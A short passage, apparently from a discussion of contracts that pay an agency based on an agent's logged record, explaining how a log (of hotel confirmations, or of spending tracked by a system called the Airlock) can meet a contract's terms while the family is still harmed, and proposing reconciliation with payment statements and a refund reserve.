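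Even with the right clauses, the record can meet the contract's requirements when something has gone wrong that it doesn't show. A record that a hotel issued a confirmation stays true after the hotel cancels the booking, so a contract that requires only the confirmation could pay the agency when the family has no room. Similarly, if the log shows €1,990 of spending and the payment provider adds an unexpected €20 fee, the logged total is still within the budget but the family has spent €2,010. The Airlock can record the maximum charge before it sends each payment, but this protects the family only if the provider charges no more than that. The parties could compare the log with the provider's statements to find the extra charge, and set money aside in advance to refund it.
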